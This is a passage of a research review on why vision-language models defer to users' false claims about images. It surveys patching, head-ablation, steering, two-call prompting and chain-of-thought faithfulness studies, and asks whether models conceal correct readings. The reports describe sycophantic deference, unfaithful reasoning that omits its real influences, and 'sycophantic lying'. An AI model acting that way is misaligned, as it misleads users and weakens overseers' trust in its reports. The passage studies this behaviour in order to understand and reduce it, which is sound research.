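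The task also determines which tokens matter. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tests this in Qwen3-VL-4B by replacing the states of all the question's words, at every layer, with those from a run on a different photo. When the model had to name an object in a natural photo, 97% of its answers still followed the image tokens, but 91% followed the copied states when it had to say where one object was relative to another. Offering a list of possible answers also gave the copied states more influence when the model named objects.

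In the knockouts on the same model, blocking the direct route from the image to the last token did little harm, but the patching shows that the model normally uses this route to name objects. It switches to the route through the question's words when the direct route is blocked. Answering whether there is a dog on the bench involves both recognising a dog and locating it, so the evidence could take either route.

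### What a flip can establish

The four studies of conflicts and errors disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because each copies a different kind of answer into a different kind of run.

| Study | What differs between the runs | Answer the donor supports | Receiving run before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | The example, with the opposite correct answer | The receiving run's wrong answer | Wrong |
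| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | The object's colour | The usual colour | Usually correct |
| Zhou and colleagues | The count | The edited count, weakly | Usually correct |
| Lietzow and colleagues | The question | The photo's colour or the usual one | Correct |

None of these studies copies a correct reading into a run that had misreported the photo or includes a false claim from a user, so the bench experiment still has to be done.

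Even a clear flip in that experiment wouldn't show that the model had been suppressing a correct answer. If the neutral run's state turns "yes" into "no", the state at that position can control the answer. But the "no" came from the neutral run, and the model might never have reached it when it read the false claim.

A test for suppression has to use only what the false-claim run already contains. An experimenter could disable a component in that run, such as an attention head that copies from the claim. If the answer then becomes "no" for the empty bench and stays "yes" for a bench with a dog, the run must have contained the visual evidence, and the disabled component must have helped stop it from affecting the answer.

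## Attention heads and steering: whether the image answer can be restored

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, came close to running this test for suppression. They looked for attention heads that push a model towards a false premise, then switched those heads off. Their questions come from MMMC, a benchmark in which the text misdescribes an object, attribute or relation in the photo. The questions presuppose the falsehood rather than assert it outright as a user might, but the rival answer still comes from the prompt.

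### How path patching scores a head

Suppose an image shows a pigeon on a bench and the question is about "the dog". Jiang and colleagues use path patching to score attention heads one at a time.

1. Run the model on the misleading question and compute the hallucination advantage, $\mathcal{L} = \log P(\text{dog}) - \log P(\text{pigeon})$.
2. Run it on the same photo with a neutral version of the question, and save every head's output.
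3. Repeat the misleading run with one head's output replaced by the saved one, and compute $\mathcal{L}$ again.
4. Subtract the new value from the original, and average over 256 examples.

In an invented example, "dog" has a probability of 0.6 and "pigeon" 0.1, so the advantage is $\ln 6 = 1.79$. Replacing one head's output changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.2, which lowers the advantage to 0.92, so that head scores +0.87 and counts as a driving head. Replacing another head's output changes them to 0.7 and 0.07, which raises the advantage to 2.30, so that head scores −0.51 and counts as a resisting head.

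A head that supports "pigeon" equally under both questions scores about zero, however much the model relies on it. A resisting head has to favour "pigeon" over "dog" more strongly under the misleading question than under the neutral one, which makes it a candidate for a component that registers the contradiction. But Jiang and colleagues compare misleading questions only with neutral ones, so the same heads might also respond to a question that correctly presupposes a pigeon.

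### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

In all five models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, both groups of heads are mostly in the middle and late layers. The driving heads' scores total 1.51 times those of the resisting heads on average. The resisting group is more concentrated. Its top five heads contribute 27.2% of its total score, while the top five driving heads contribute 14.0% of theirs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that many heads weakly favouring the false premise outweigh a few that strongly resist it.

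The method makes a larger driving total almost inevitable, though. The misleading question raises the advantage of the false answer, so replacing the model's states with those from the neutral run should lower that advantage. If the heads' effects are roughly additive, the positive scores will outweigh the negative ones. The difference in concentration is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it.

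The best evidence comes from setting the heads' outputs to zero on 500 new examples, which uses nothing from the neutral run. In every model, zeroing the driving heads made the model follow the false premise less often, and zeroing the resisting heads made it follow the premise more often. Zeroing an equal number of random heads changed little. Jiang and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole network, so a stricter control would draw them from the same layers as the driving heads.

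The driving heads were found using object questions, but they also affect answers to other kinds of questions. In LLaVA-NeXT, zeroing 50 of the 1,024 heads cut the rate of following false claims about attributes from 65.4% to 33.0%. In Qwen3-VL, the rate of following false claims about relations fell only from 58.8% to 55.5%.

### What switching the heads off gains and costs

Jiang and colleagues turned this into a method called MACI, which zeroes the driving heads only when a probe on the resisting heads detects a conflict. The probe has an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95 on object questions. Each misleading question is paired with a neutral question about the same photo, so a classifier that uses only the text might do as well.

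The table gives percentages. SCI is a second test set, in which the text substitutes another object for the one in the photo.

| Model | Follows false premise | With MACI | Correct on neutral questions | With MACI | Follows false premise (SCI) | With MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 41.2 |
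| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 94.8 | 83.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 99.2 | 95.8 |

On MMMC, MACI removes about 41% of LLaVA-NeXT's errors but only 14% to 16% of those in the two Qwen models. CALRD, the decoding method that blends in an earlier layer, also did little for Qwen3-VL. The loss in accuracy depends partly on which language model grades the replies. For LLaVA-7B, it is 6.5 points with one grader and 1.5 with another.

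These figures don't show that the image answer was restored. The grader counts replies that follow the false premise, so a model that stops describing a dog gets credit whether it answers "pigeon", names another absent animal or replies vaguely. Average reply quality, rated from 0 to 4, fell in four models and stayed level in Qwen3-VL. If that rating covers the misleading questions, the new replies were on the whole no better than the old ones.

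In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) counted corrected answers to plain false statements such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 78% of these statements. Copying internal states from a run where the model had correctly answered "FALSE" corrected about 23% of the trials, and a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect. But the correction relied on a "FALSE" answer supplied by the other run. Thube also places the effect in cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have, so it is hard to say which components the experiment changed.

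### When the rival answer comes from memory

The other head-level studies test conflicts between the photo and what the model has learned. Lietzow and colleagues, who asked for the colour of a blue strawberry "here" or "usually", also patched single heads. Their restoration score $R$ again measures how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes, but the gap is in $\Delta = \text{score(red)} - \text{score(blue)}$ rather than in a probability.

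Suppose $\Delta$ is +3 in the "usually" run, so the model answers "red", and −5 in the "here" run, so it answers "blue". Copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers $\Delta$ from +3 to +1. The score is $R = (1-3)/(-5-3) = 0.25$, which means $\Delta$ has moved a quarter of the way to its value in the "here" run. The model still answers "red", and the answer would change to "blue" once $R$ passed 3/8.

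Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads stood out on this score, mostly in the second half of the network. Zeroing those that carried the donor's answer in both directions switched 68–96% of the "usually" answers to the photo's colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the "here" answers to the usual colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the photo by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

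Some of this asymmetry could come from the margins. In the example, a shift of 3 is enough to change the "usually" answer, but changing the "here" answer takes a shift of 5, so shifts of the same size would flip the "usually" answer more often. The models answered the "usually" question correctly for only 18% to 56% of the recoloured photos, which suggests that their margins were often small. Margins can't explain all of the asymmetry, because $R$ corrects for them and still rises earlier in the network when the donor is the "here" run.

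Alternatively, the heads may transmit the word "usually" rather than the knowledge that strawberries are red. Without that word, the natural reply would be the colour in the photo. When Lietzow and colleagues chose heads by changing the photo instead of the question, zeroing them flipped up to 40.6% of the photo-based answers in one model and 1.8% in another. So in some models, photo-based answers also depend on particular heads.

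In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to steer models both toward and away from the image's answer. They showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B images of odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, each with a sentence to complete ("The wolf is howling at the"). They used a layer readout of each attention head to pick the 20 heads that most favoured words like "sun" and the 20 that most favoured words like "moon". To favour the image's answer, they increased the first group's attention to the image and reduced the second group's attention to the text.

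In LLaVA-NeXT, this lowered the share of cases that favoured the memory word from 27% to 16%, restoring the photo's word in about two fifths of the cases that had favoured memory. The opposite change raised the share to 74%, reversing nearly two thirds of the cases that had favoured the photo. Applying the same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. Ortu and colleagues also found that reducing the first group's attention to the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged. That test covers only the change that favours the memory word, so it doesn't show whether restoring the photo's word also leaves accuracy unchanged.

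A single direction can also control the balance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested six models on altered images with two instructions, to consider only the image or to ignore it. An image counts as correct only if the model follows both. The models managed this for 14.7% of images on average. The researchers then removed the instructions and set the hidden state's component along a learned unit vector $u$ to a constant $c$:

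$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

One value of $c$ favours the image and another favours memory. This raised the score to 37.7%, compared with 52.7% for fine-tuning.

A random vector scored 5.9%, which the researchers take as a sign that it disrupts the model, but it may have had no effect. Without an instruction, a vector with no effect leaves the model giving the same answer both times, which scores zero. The result therefore shows that the vector's direction matters, but not that a wrong direction does harm.

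### What could carry over to a user's claim

The most promising result these papers share is that a small share of heads, mostly past the early layers, can change the answer, whether the competing answer comes from the prompt or from the model's memory. The heads may differ between the two cases. Jiang and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so comparing their lists of heads would be a quick first check. Zeroing the memory heads while a user insists that a pictured pigeon is a dog would be more informative, but these papers don't test that.

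The image answer may also be harder to restore when it conflicts with a user's claim. Li and colleagues paired each altered image with a sentence stating the same unusual fact. When told to follow the evidence, the unmodified models did so 73.9% of the time for the sentence but only 45.7% of the time for the image. When told to ignore the evidence, they did so about equally well for both. No sentence competed directly with an image, but the result suggests that stated text would compete with the image more strongly than memory does.

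PaliGemma, one of the model families that Lietzow and colleagues tested, gives another reason for caution, because a method that works by redirecting attention could fail there. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads shift about a fifth of their attention between image and text depending on the question. In PaliGemma, they attend to the image about equally regardless of the question, but the content they pick up changes.

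None of these studies covers pushback over several turns. The closest evidence on that comes from text-only models.

### Readable in many places, steerable in few

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a factual question, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Linear probes predict whether the model then drops a correct answer. In Gemma, probe accuracy reaches 99.6% on the full hidden state and 97.3% on the feed-forward steps. Among the attention heads, only a small set in the middle layers shows a strong signal.

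The components rank differently by steering effect than by probe accuracy, so the most accurate probe is a poor guide to where steering will change the behaviour. In Llama, steering the selected heads along their probes' directions cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. Steering the full hidden state or the feed-forward steps lowered it only to about 44%, and steering the heads in random directions lowered it to 42.7%.

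Genadi and colleagues don't give a separate score for cases where the user is right to doubt the answer, but it can be estimated because their percentages fit a test set of 164 questions.

| | Gemma, before | Gemma, steered | Llama, before | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 86 | 90 | 85 | 84 |
| Dropped after the doubt | 35 | 31 | 44 | 21 |
| Wrong first answers | 78 | 74 | 79 | 80 |
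| Corrected after the doubt | 19 | 29 | 20 | 18 |

The result is encouraging for Llama, because steering halved the harmful changes and kept nearly all of the useful ones. For Gemma, harmful changes fell by only four, and most of the gain in accuracy after the doubt came from the model correcting wrong answers.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how easily a researcher can find a spurious direction. They took the hidden state just before the second answer in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and computed the average difference between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm. In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen, this direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.81, but the AUC fell to 0.53 when they held out whole questions for testing. Qwen's hidden state has 1,536 components, so a direction can easily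 separate 52 examples by accident.

With the full data, the best AUCs on held-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. Shuffled labels gave thresholds of about 0.57 and 0.58, so only Qwen may have a trace of a signal. The same method perfectly separated prompts with and without pushback, which rules out a broken method. But that difference is so obvious that detecting it is little evidence that the method could find a subtle signal.

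The result doesn't contradict Genadi and colleagues' steering results, since Aamir and Bin Adil ran no steering and examined only the full hidden state, where Genadi and colleagues' steering also worked poorly. The gap between probes that score 99.6% and probes near chance is harder to explain. Model size may contribute. Timing may also contribute, because a probe that reads states after the reply has begun could detect an apology instead of a coming change of answer.

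### Controls for a steering claim

Adding a random direction of the same length at the same place shows how much of a steering effect comes from disturbance alone. In Llama's heads, random directions produced about a third of the improvement that the probes' directions did. Anyone who compared steering only with the unmodified model would have attributed the whole improvement to the probes' directions.

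Cases where the user is right are just as important. Consider two invented interventions on the bench photos, half of which contain a dog.

| | Accepts false claim | Accepts true claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Steering A | 40% | 93% | 53 points |
| Steering B | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

A and B both halve deference, but only A makes the model better at telling true claims from false ones. B makes the model disagree more, much as raising image attention did with LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SY.

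The same problem may affect results that show little loss of accuracy. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) scaled down selected attention and feed-forward steps while five models answered POPE's yes/no questions. False "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy dropped by at most two points. Scaling down random components didn't help. In LLaVA-1.6, the rate of false "yes" answers fell from 5.0% to 3.0% with no loss of accuracy. But that fall should have raised accuracy, so if accuracy only stayed level, the model lost about as many correct "yes" answers as false ones.

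Researchers need to test general accuracy separately, on questions unrelated to the conflict. Scaling down all 30 components found in LLaVA-1.6 lowered accuracy by nine points, so Liu and colleagues scaled down only the ten strongest. In Genadi and colleagues' experiments, steering four of Llama's feed-forward layers at once lowered the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%, before any user had objected. A model whose replies are breaking down may also defer less. Researchers therefore need to choose the strength of an intervention on separate examples, measuring accuracy and deference together.

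### What a restored answer would show

Suppose an intervention passes these controls and the model says "pigeon" despite the user's claim. This suggests that the model already had that information only if the intervention couldn't have supplied it. A patch from a neutral run can supply "pigeon" directly. A fixed vector can't contain the right answers for hundreds of different photos, but it can push the model towards "no", which is enough to correctly answer a yes/no question about an absent dog.

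Open-ended questions are therefore a much better test. If zeroing the same heads makes a model output "pigeon" for one photo and "cat" for the next, the difference must come from the photos. The colour experiments by Lietzow and colleagues meet this standard. Their models had access to the colour in the photo in the same runs where they answered with the object's usual colour.

The model may be able to access the image answer without having worked it out before the intervention. With the driving heads turned off, later layers could read the image tokens and identify the pigeon for the first time. An experimenter could test this by also blocking attention to the image tokens from the layer of the intervention onward. If the model still answers "pigeon", earlier layers had already extracted it.

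Failing to bring "pigeon" back doesn't prove that the information was missing, because the researchers may have changed the wrong components. Liu and colleagues offer more direct evidence that it may be missing. They added noise to the image tokens, then restored single components from the run without noise. On questions the model had answered wrongly, most of the components that usually support the correct answer now supported the wrong one. But the run without noise had also produced the wrong answer, so restoring part of it would tend to push the model towards the error, whatever the components had encoded about the photo.

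Even if earlier layers had already extracted the answer from the image, that would not establish concealment, because a model can represent "pigeon" in its middle layers without ever comparing it with the user's "dog".

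## What models report when asked separately or made to reason aloud

Probes, patches and steering all require access to a model's hidden states. Outsiders don't have that access for closed models such as GPT-5.1, so they can only study what these models write. A model's description of the image in a separate call, or the reasoning it writes before it answers, could show whether it registers that a user's claim is false.

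### Describing the image before reading the false text

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang tested whether models answer better if they describe an image before reading a false sentence about it. Of the 998 cases, half use ordinary photos and half use AI-generated images of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave. For each odd scene, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and a false sentence describing the ordinary scene a reader would expect. The prompt presents this sentence as context, not as the user's claim.

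The procedure has two calls.

1. The model receives the image and the question, and writes a report of what it sees with a confidence score.
2. The model receives the question, the false sentence and the report, but not the image, and gives the final answer. Its instructions are to trust a confident report over the sentence and to answer about this image, not about what is typical.

GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on the odd scenes when it received the image and the false sentence together. Its separate report, graded as if it were the answer, scored 49.7%. The two-call procedure scored 63.7% when the first call also included the false sentence, and 84.2% when it didn't. The table gives all six models' scores in percent.

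| Model | Image only | Image and false text | Separate report | Two calls, first sees the text | Two calls, first doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
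| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the false sentence than with the image alone. The other five models improved, probably because the prompt with the sentence also included an instruction to prioritise the image in a conflict. Leaving the sentence out of the first call raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by 3.5 to 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by about five. Part of GPT-5.1's gain may come from a difference in wording, because the first-call prompt that includes the sentence also describes it as possibly containing important information and suggests using it to identify objects.

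### Questions about what is usual

GPT-5.1's score of 7.9% makes it seem to defer to the text much more often than it does. Many of the questions ask what is usually the case. One asks what food people usually heat in a microwave, and the only answer marked correct is "ice cream", because that is what the image shows. "Leftovers" answers the question as worded but gets no credit. Because it also matches the false sentence, it counts among the 92% of GPT-5.1's answers that followed the text.

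GPT-5.1 scored only 17.8% even when the sentence accurately described the odd scene. Under the same prompt, replacing the true sentence with a false one lowered its score by about ten points. Lai and Huang suggest that even true text can interfere with a model's reading of an unusual image. The wording of the questions is a simpler explanation, and it also explains how Claude Sonnet 4.5 could score 8.6% with no text.

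Two other results are better evidence that GPT-5.1 defers. On the ordinary photos, where the image matches the usual answer, false text lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%. Lai and Huang also had GPT-4o write new text for 100 of the odd scenes, and on these GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% with true text and 68.0% with false text. The drop was about 25 points in both tests. GPT-4o may have rewritten the questions too, since new sentences alone are unlikely to have raised the score with true text from 17.8% to 93.0%.

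The advantage of the two-call procedure also depends on the source of the text. With GPT-4o's text, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-VL-Instruct and Kimi-K2.5 did better when they received the image and the false text together.

### What a separate report can establish

The second call doesn't include the image, so a correct answer about an odd scene must nearly always come from the report. GPT-5.1 reached 84.2%, so most of its reports must have contained the relevant detail, even though they scored only 49.7% when graded as answers. Kimi-K2.5's report on an ancient warrior shows how this can happen. It correctly named an electric guitar, then added the spears, swords and shields that such warriors typically carry. The second call reduced this to "electric guitar".

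So GPT-5.1 can read most of these images when asked separately. Like a correct answer to a neutral question, this is evidence against loss in encoding, but it leaves the other three explanations open because the model never saw the false text in that run. The two-way choices in the J-lens experiment and the forced choice on X-rays have a similar limit, since both change the question the model has to answer.

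One of Lai and Huang's controls is closer to the run in which a model defers. They gave GPT-5.1 the image and the false sentence together and told it to list the visual evidence, list the claims in the text, state whether the two conflict, and then answer for this image. It scored 73.5%, so the false sentence didn't stop it from reading most of the images correctly. But GPT-5.1 may not explicitly compare the text with the image unless asked, as it was here.

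The instructions seem to matter more than the extra call. In another control, a second call received a description of the image and the false sentence, but for conflicts it was told only to use its best judgement. GPT-5.1 scored 11.8%. Because the call wasn't told to answer about this particular image, "leftovers" was again a reasonable reply to a question about what people usually heat.

### Reasoning under pressure from a user

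Written reasoning has an advantage over a separate report because it comes from the same run as the answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* studies the reasoning of five models when a user directly states a wrong answer. Islam and colleagues drew 462 questions from four datasets: 62 about clock faces, 150 yes/no questions about pathology images, 150 maths problems with figures and 100 questions about stereotypes in photos. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without pressure.

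The user then gave the wrong answer as a bare statement, a belief, a firm conviction, an expert's opinion or a consensus. The user did so either in the same message as the question or in a follow-up after the model had answered. The table shows, in percent, how often the model's answer changed to match the user's, averaged over these five forms. The last column shows how often the answer matched the user's and the judges found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

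| Model | Same message | Follow-up | Sound reasoning, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0 | 23.6 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6 | 54.5 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 36.9 | 10.8 | 0.0–0.1 |

In the same message, the bare statement ("The answer is B") was the most effective form, averaging 58%, while "I am absolutely convinced the answer is B" averaged only 24%. A bare statement placed straight after a question may look more like part of the exercise than one person's opinion, so some models may have treated it as given information.

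The highest rates come from the pathology images, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the user's answer in 95.5% of follow-ups. But Claude had answered only 94 of the 150 pathology questions correctly without pressure, and guessing would get about 75 right. If Claude guessed at even odds on every question it couldn't answer, it could answer 38 and guessed the other 112, getting 56 of those right by luck. Lucky guesses would make up about 60% of the questions that passed the filter. For GPT-5.4-Mini, which got 83 right, the figure would be about 80%.

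A model that guessed its answer has no correct reading of the image to abandon, so accepting the user's answer may be sensible. On the stereotype questions, where Claude got 89 of 100 right, it deferred less than 1% of the time. Islam and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to how open the visual evidence is to reinterpretation, but how often the model could read the image at all would explain it equally well.

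### Readings that reverse and descriptions that bend

GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview settled their disagreements. The two judges read what each tested model had written with and without pressure, and looked for four signs that the user's claim had corrupted its reasoning. The table illustrates each sign with the empty bench example and relates it to the four ways a model can reach a wrong answer.

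| Sign | Version for the bench | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the image shifts towards the claim | "A dog is lying on the slats." | Revised |
| The user's belief is the reason for reconsidering | "The user sees a dog, so I must have missed it." | Outweighed, or revised if the description also changes |
| A correct conclusion reverses with no new visual evidence | "The bench is empty. The dog is a retriever." | Outweighed |
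| The reasoning admits the correct answer, then reinterprets the image to fit the claim | "It looks empty, but that shadow could be a dog." | Outweighed, then revised |

None of the signs would show that evidence had failed to reach the answer. Such a failure might produce reasoning that doesn't mention the seat, but the judges had no category for that.

The judges were reliable at deciding whether reasoning was corrupted. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies and agreed with the judges at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But Islam and colleagues don't count the four signs separately, so their results don't show whether models reverse a correct reading of the image more often than they distort their description of it.

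The closest evidence is the point where a model's reasoning first shifts towards the user's claim. For clock questions, the shift began in the description of the image in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For stereotype questions, it began with a reference to the user's belief in 64% to 100% of cases. The pathology and maths questions showed a mixture of the two.

These figures are weak evidence because agreement between the researchers and the judges on this label was only 0.28 to 0.48, and no model had more than 17 clock questions left after the filter. The judges also recorded only the earliest shift, which would inflate the count for the image description if models usually begin their reasoning by describing the image.

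Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, looked for reversals directly by asking models which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera and adding cues, including the hint "According to me, the answer is (B)". Some models compared the objects correctly, then gave the opposite answer. In one example, the model described the layout implied by the hint as spatially impossible but still gave the hinted answer because it treated the hint as an instruction. In another, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer, without mentioning the cue.

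Such inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one, so the cues probably caused some of the reversals. But the judge, GPT-4.1, also counted as inconsistent reasoning that argued for one option and then gave the other option's letter, which could be a slip rather than a reversal.

### Putting the correct reasoning back

Islam and colleagues tested whether the corrupted reasoning causes the wrong answer, using questions on which a model had deferred under all five forms of pressure. They replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, kept the image and the user's claim, and let the model produce only the final answer. This corrected 79.2% of 144 answers to maths problems but only 31.4% of 102 answers about pathology images. The share of maths answers corrected ranged from 50%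 for GPT-5.4-Mini to about 95% for Gemini and Grok.

The maths result shows only that the written reasoning can control the answer, because the restored reasoning supplies the correct answer from outside, as a patch from a neutral run does.

The pathology result is more surprising, with the model giving the wrong answer directly after its own correct reasoning in more than two thirds of cases. When the models wrote their own reasoning under pressure, the judges found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in at most 0.5% of replies. The user's claim can evidently outweigh a correct written conclusion, at least when that conclusion may have been a guess.

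The position of the reasoning may also matter. In the follow-up setting, the model's correct reasoning was already in the conversation when the user objected, but Claude still deferred more often than when the claim came in the same message. In the restoration experiment, the correct reasoning came after the claim and immediately before the answer.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

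Reasoning is faithful here if it reflects what determined the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures this by editing one object out of an image, then checking how far the model's answer probabilities shift and whether its reasoning mentions the object. If removing a backpack lowers the probability of "hiking" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises another answer's probability by the same amount, the shift is 0.3. Faithful reasoning should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

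Written reasoning is a poor guide to which objects influenced a model's answer. Across eight open models, the correlation between the reasoning and the objects' influence averaged 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on another when the model reasoned before answering. The averages were 0.303 and 0.264 when it answered first and explained afterwards.

Some of this weakness is noise that no explanation could predict. In a control with Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers ran images through the same editor without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, its answers shifted by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. Answers that follow reasoning seem less stable, which may explain part of the gap between the two formats. The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, so the results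 may not carry over to models trained to reason.

Models also leave out influences that would be hard to justify. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models relied on a person's gender when judging whether their hair was blond, but no model mentioned this in its reasoning. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned relying on hints in the text fairly often, but hardly ever mentioned relying on subtle visual cues. The other models almost never mentioned relying on an inserted cue. The published reasoning of closed models may be incomplete, because OpenAI released only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and the researchers had to prompt Gemini 2.5 to write its reasoning into the reply.

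Outside researchers can compare what a model writes with its hidden states only if the model is open. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) makes this comparison on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of text questions, and finds that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how content moves through the network, not in any single layer.

Even so, some inferences from written reasoning do not require it to be faithful. If a model writes "the bench is empty" after the user has mentioned a dog, it has extracted that fact from the photo in the same run, barring a lucky guess, even if the sentence had no effect on its answer. A description of a dog on the slats is much weaker evidence that the user's claim changed how the model read the photo, because the model might have written it to fit an answer it already favoured.

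Reversals can also happen without a false claim. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) warns that models can describe an image accurately at every step and still get the final answer wrong. To attribute reversals to the user's false claim, a researcher would need to show that they are less common when the same question comes with no claim or a true one.

Where that comparison holds, reversals are the best evidence outsiders have that a closed model can read the image correctly in the same run in which it defers to the user. But they are poor evidence of concealment, because a model that writes "the bench is empty" in reasoning visible to the user hasn't withheld it. Reasoning that never mentions the empty bench doesn't show concealment either, since the model may never have checked for a dog.

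## Whether the claim changes the model's estimate or only its answer

A user's claim that there is a dog on the bench is evidence of a dog, because people say such things more often when they are true. A model that agrees may therefore have changed its estimate of what the photo shows, or it may have kept its estimate and changed only its answer. The model's written reasoning is too unreliable to show which of these happened.

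### How far a claim should move the estimate

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the bench is empty, and the user's claim is five times likelier if a dog is there than if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{empty} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{dog} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{9}{5}$$

Odds of 9 to 5 correspond to a probability of 9/14, or about 64%. The model should become less confident, but it should still answer that the bench is empty.

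Agreeing is reasonable only if the user is more than nine times as likely to make the claim when the image contains a dog as when it doesn't. If the user is equally accurate in both cases, they must be right more than 90% of the time. A ratio of five would mean they are right 83% of the time.

| Confidence that the bench is empty | After a claim five times likelier with a dog | User accuracy needed for agreement |
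|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | Above 60% |
| 90% | 64% | Above 90% |
| 99% | 95% | Above 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | Above 99.9% |

A model given a sharp photo of the whole bench should be near the bottom row, where hardly any user is reliable enough to change the answer.

Ordinary users may be more reliable than this example assumes, because people rarely mention a dog that isn't in the photo. If users mention a dog for 40% of the photos that contain one and 1% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 40, and 90% confidence that there is no dog falls to 18%. A model that had learned this from normal conversations would do badly on a test where every claim is false. Even so, 99.9% confidence would fall only to 96%. Repeating the claim should also add little, because the same person's second statement is not independent of the first.

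### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses differ in what should happen while the claim is still in the prompt.

| Observation | If the estimate changed | If only the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal estimate | Moves towards "dog" | Stays at "empty" |
| Confidence in the new answer | Rises with the estimate | Stays low |
| Later answers, such as whether the seat is free | Fit a dog on the bench | Fit an empty bench |
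| The user can't see the reply | The answer is still "dog" | The answer may return to "empty" |
| The user wishes for a dog but doesn't assert one | Little change | The model may still agree |

To tell whether a user's claim changes the model's estimate or only its answer, an experimenter has to keep the claim in the prompt and remove only the reason to please the user. Deleting the claim can't distinguish the two, because the model's weights haven't changed and it will give its original answer either way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) instead treats a model's neutral answer as its true belief and labels a switch to the user's answer "sycophantic lying".

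*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows how several measures can separate a changed estimate from a changed answer after fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.3-70B to play a persona from a past era moved a truth probe's reading of that era's falsehoods by only 0.05 towards "true", and the model defended those falsehoods 14% of the time when challenged. Training that made the model broadly misaligned moved the reading of a different set of falsehoods by 0.28. The model defended these 56% of the time and relied on them more consistently in later reasoning.

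How much a claim changes the answer is less informative about whether the model's estimate has changed. For a claim of a given strength, Bayes' rule adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and a bias towards the user's answer could do the same. Both would change more answers when the model was undecided before the claim.

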